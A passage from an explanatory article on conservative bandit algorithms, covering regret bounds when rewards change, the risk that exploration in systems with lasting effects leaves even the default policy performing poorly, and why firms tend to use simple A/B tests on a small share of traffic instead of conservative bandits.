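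Wu and colleagues also cover rewards that change arbitrarily, provided the default's reward is fixed. The extra regret from the guarantee then rises to order K·L²/(α·μ0)², and they leave open whether a better method could reduce it. *Prudent-Banker* (2026), a more recent algorithm for this setting, keeps the expected loss relative to the default very small, even when feedback arrives late.

When actions have lasting effects, as in Google's chiller plants, returning to the default policy may not help immediately. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that exploration can leave a system in a state where even the default performs poorly for a while. Default actions might then add nothing to the budget at first, so the nine-to-one rule would allow too much exploration.

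### Evidence from practice

No one seems to have published an account of a conservative bandit running in a live product. The evidence for these methods comes from proofs, simulations and recorded data. In 2018, Katariya and colleagues wrote that companies had not widely adopted bandit algorithms for recommendations, and that they usually A/B tested a new policy on a small share α of the traffic.

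That practice may explain the lack of deployments. When rewards can't be negative, giving a new policy 10 percent of the traffic already preserves at least 90 percent of the incumbent's reward on average, and a manager can understand this without knowing what a confidence set is. The operator still has to decide when to end the test, which a conservative bandit would do automatically. But the bandit's guarantee relies on a correct reward model and a current value for the incumbent, so someone would have to keep checking both.
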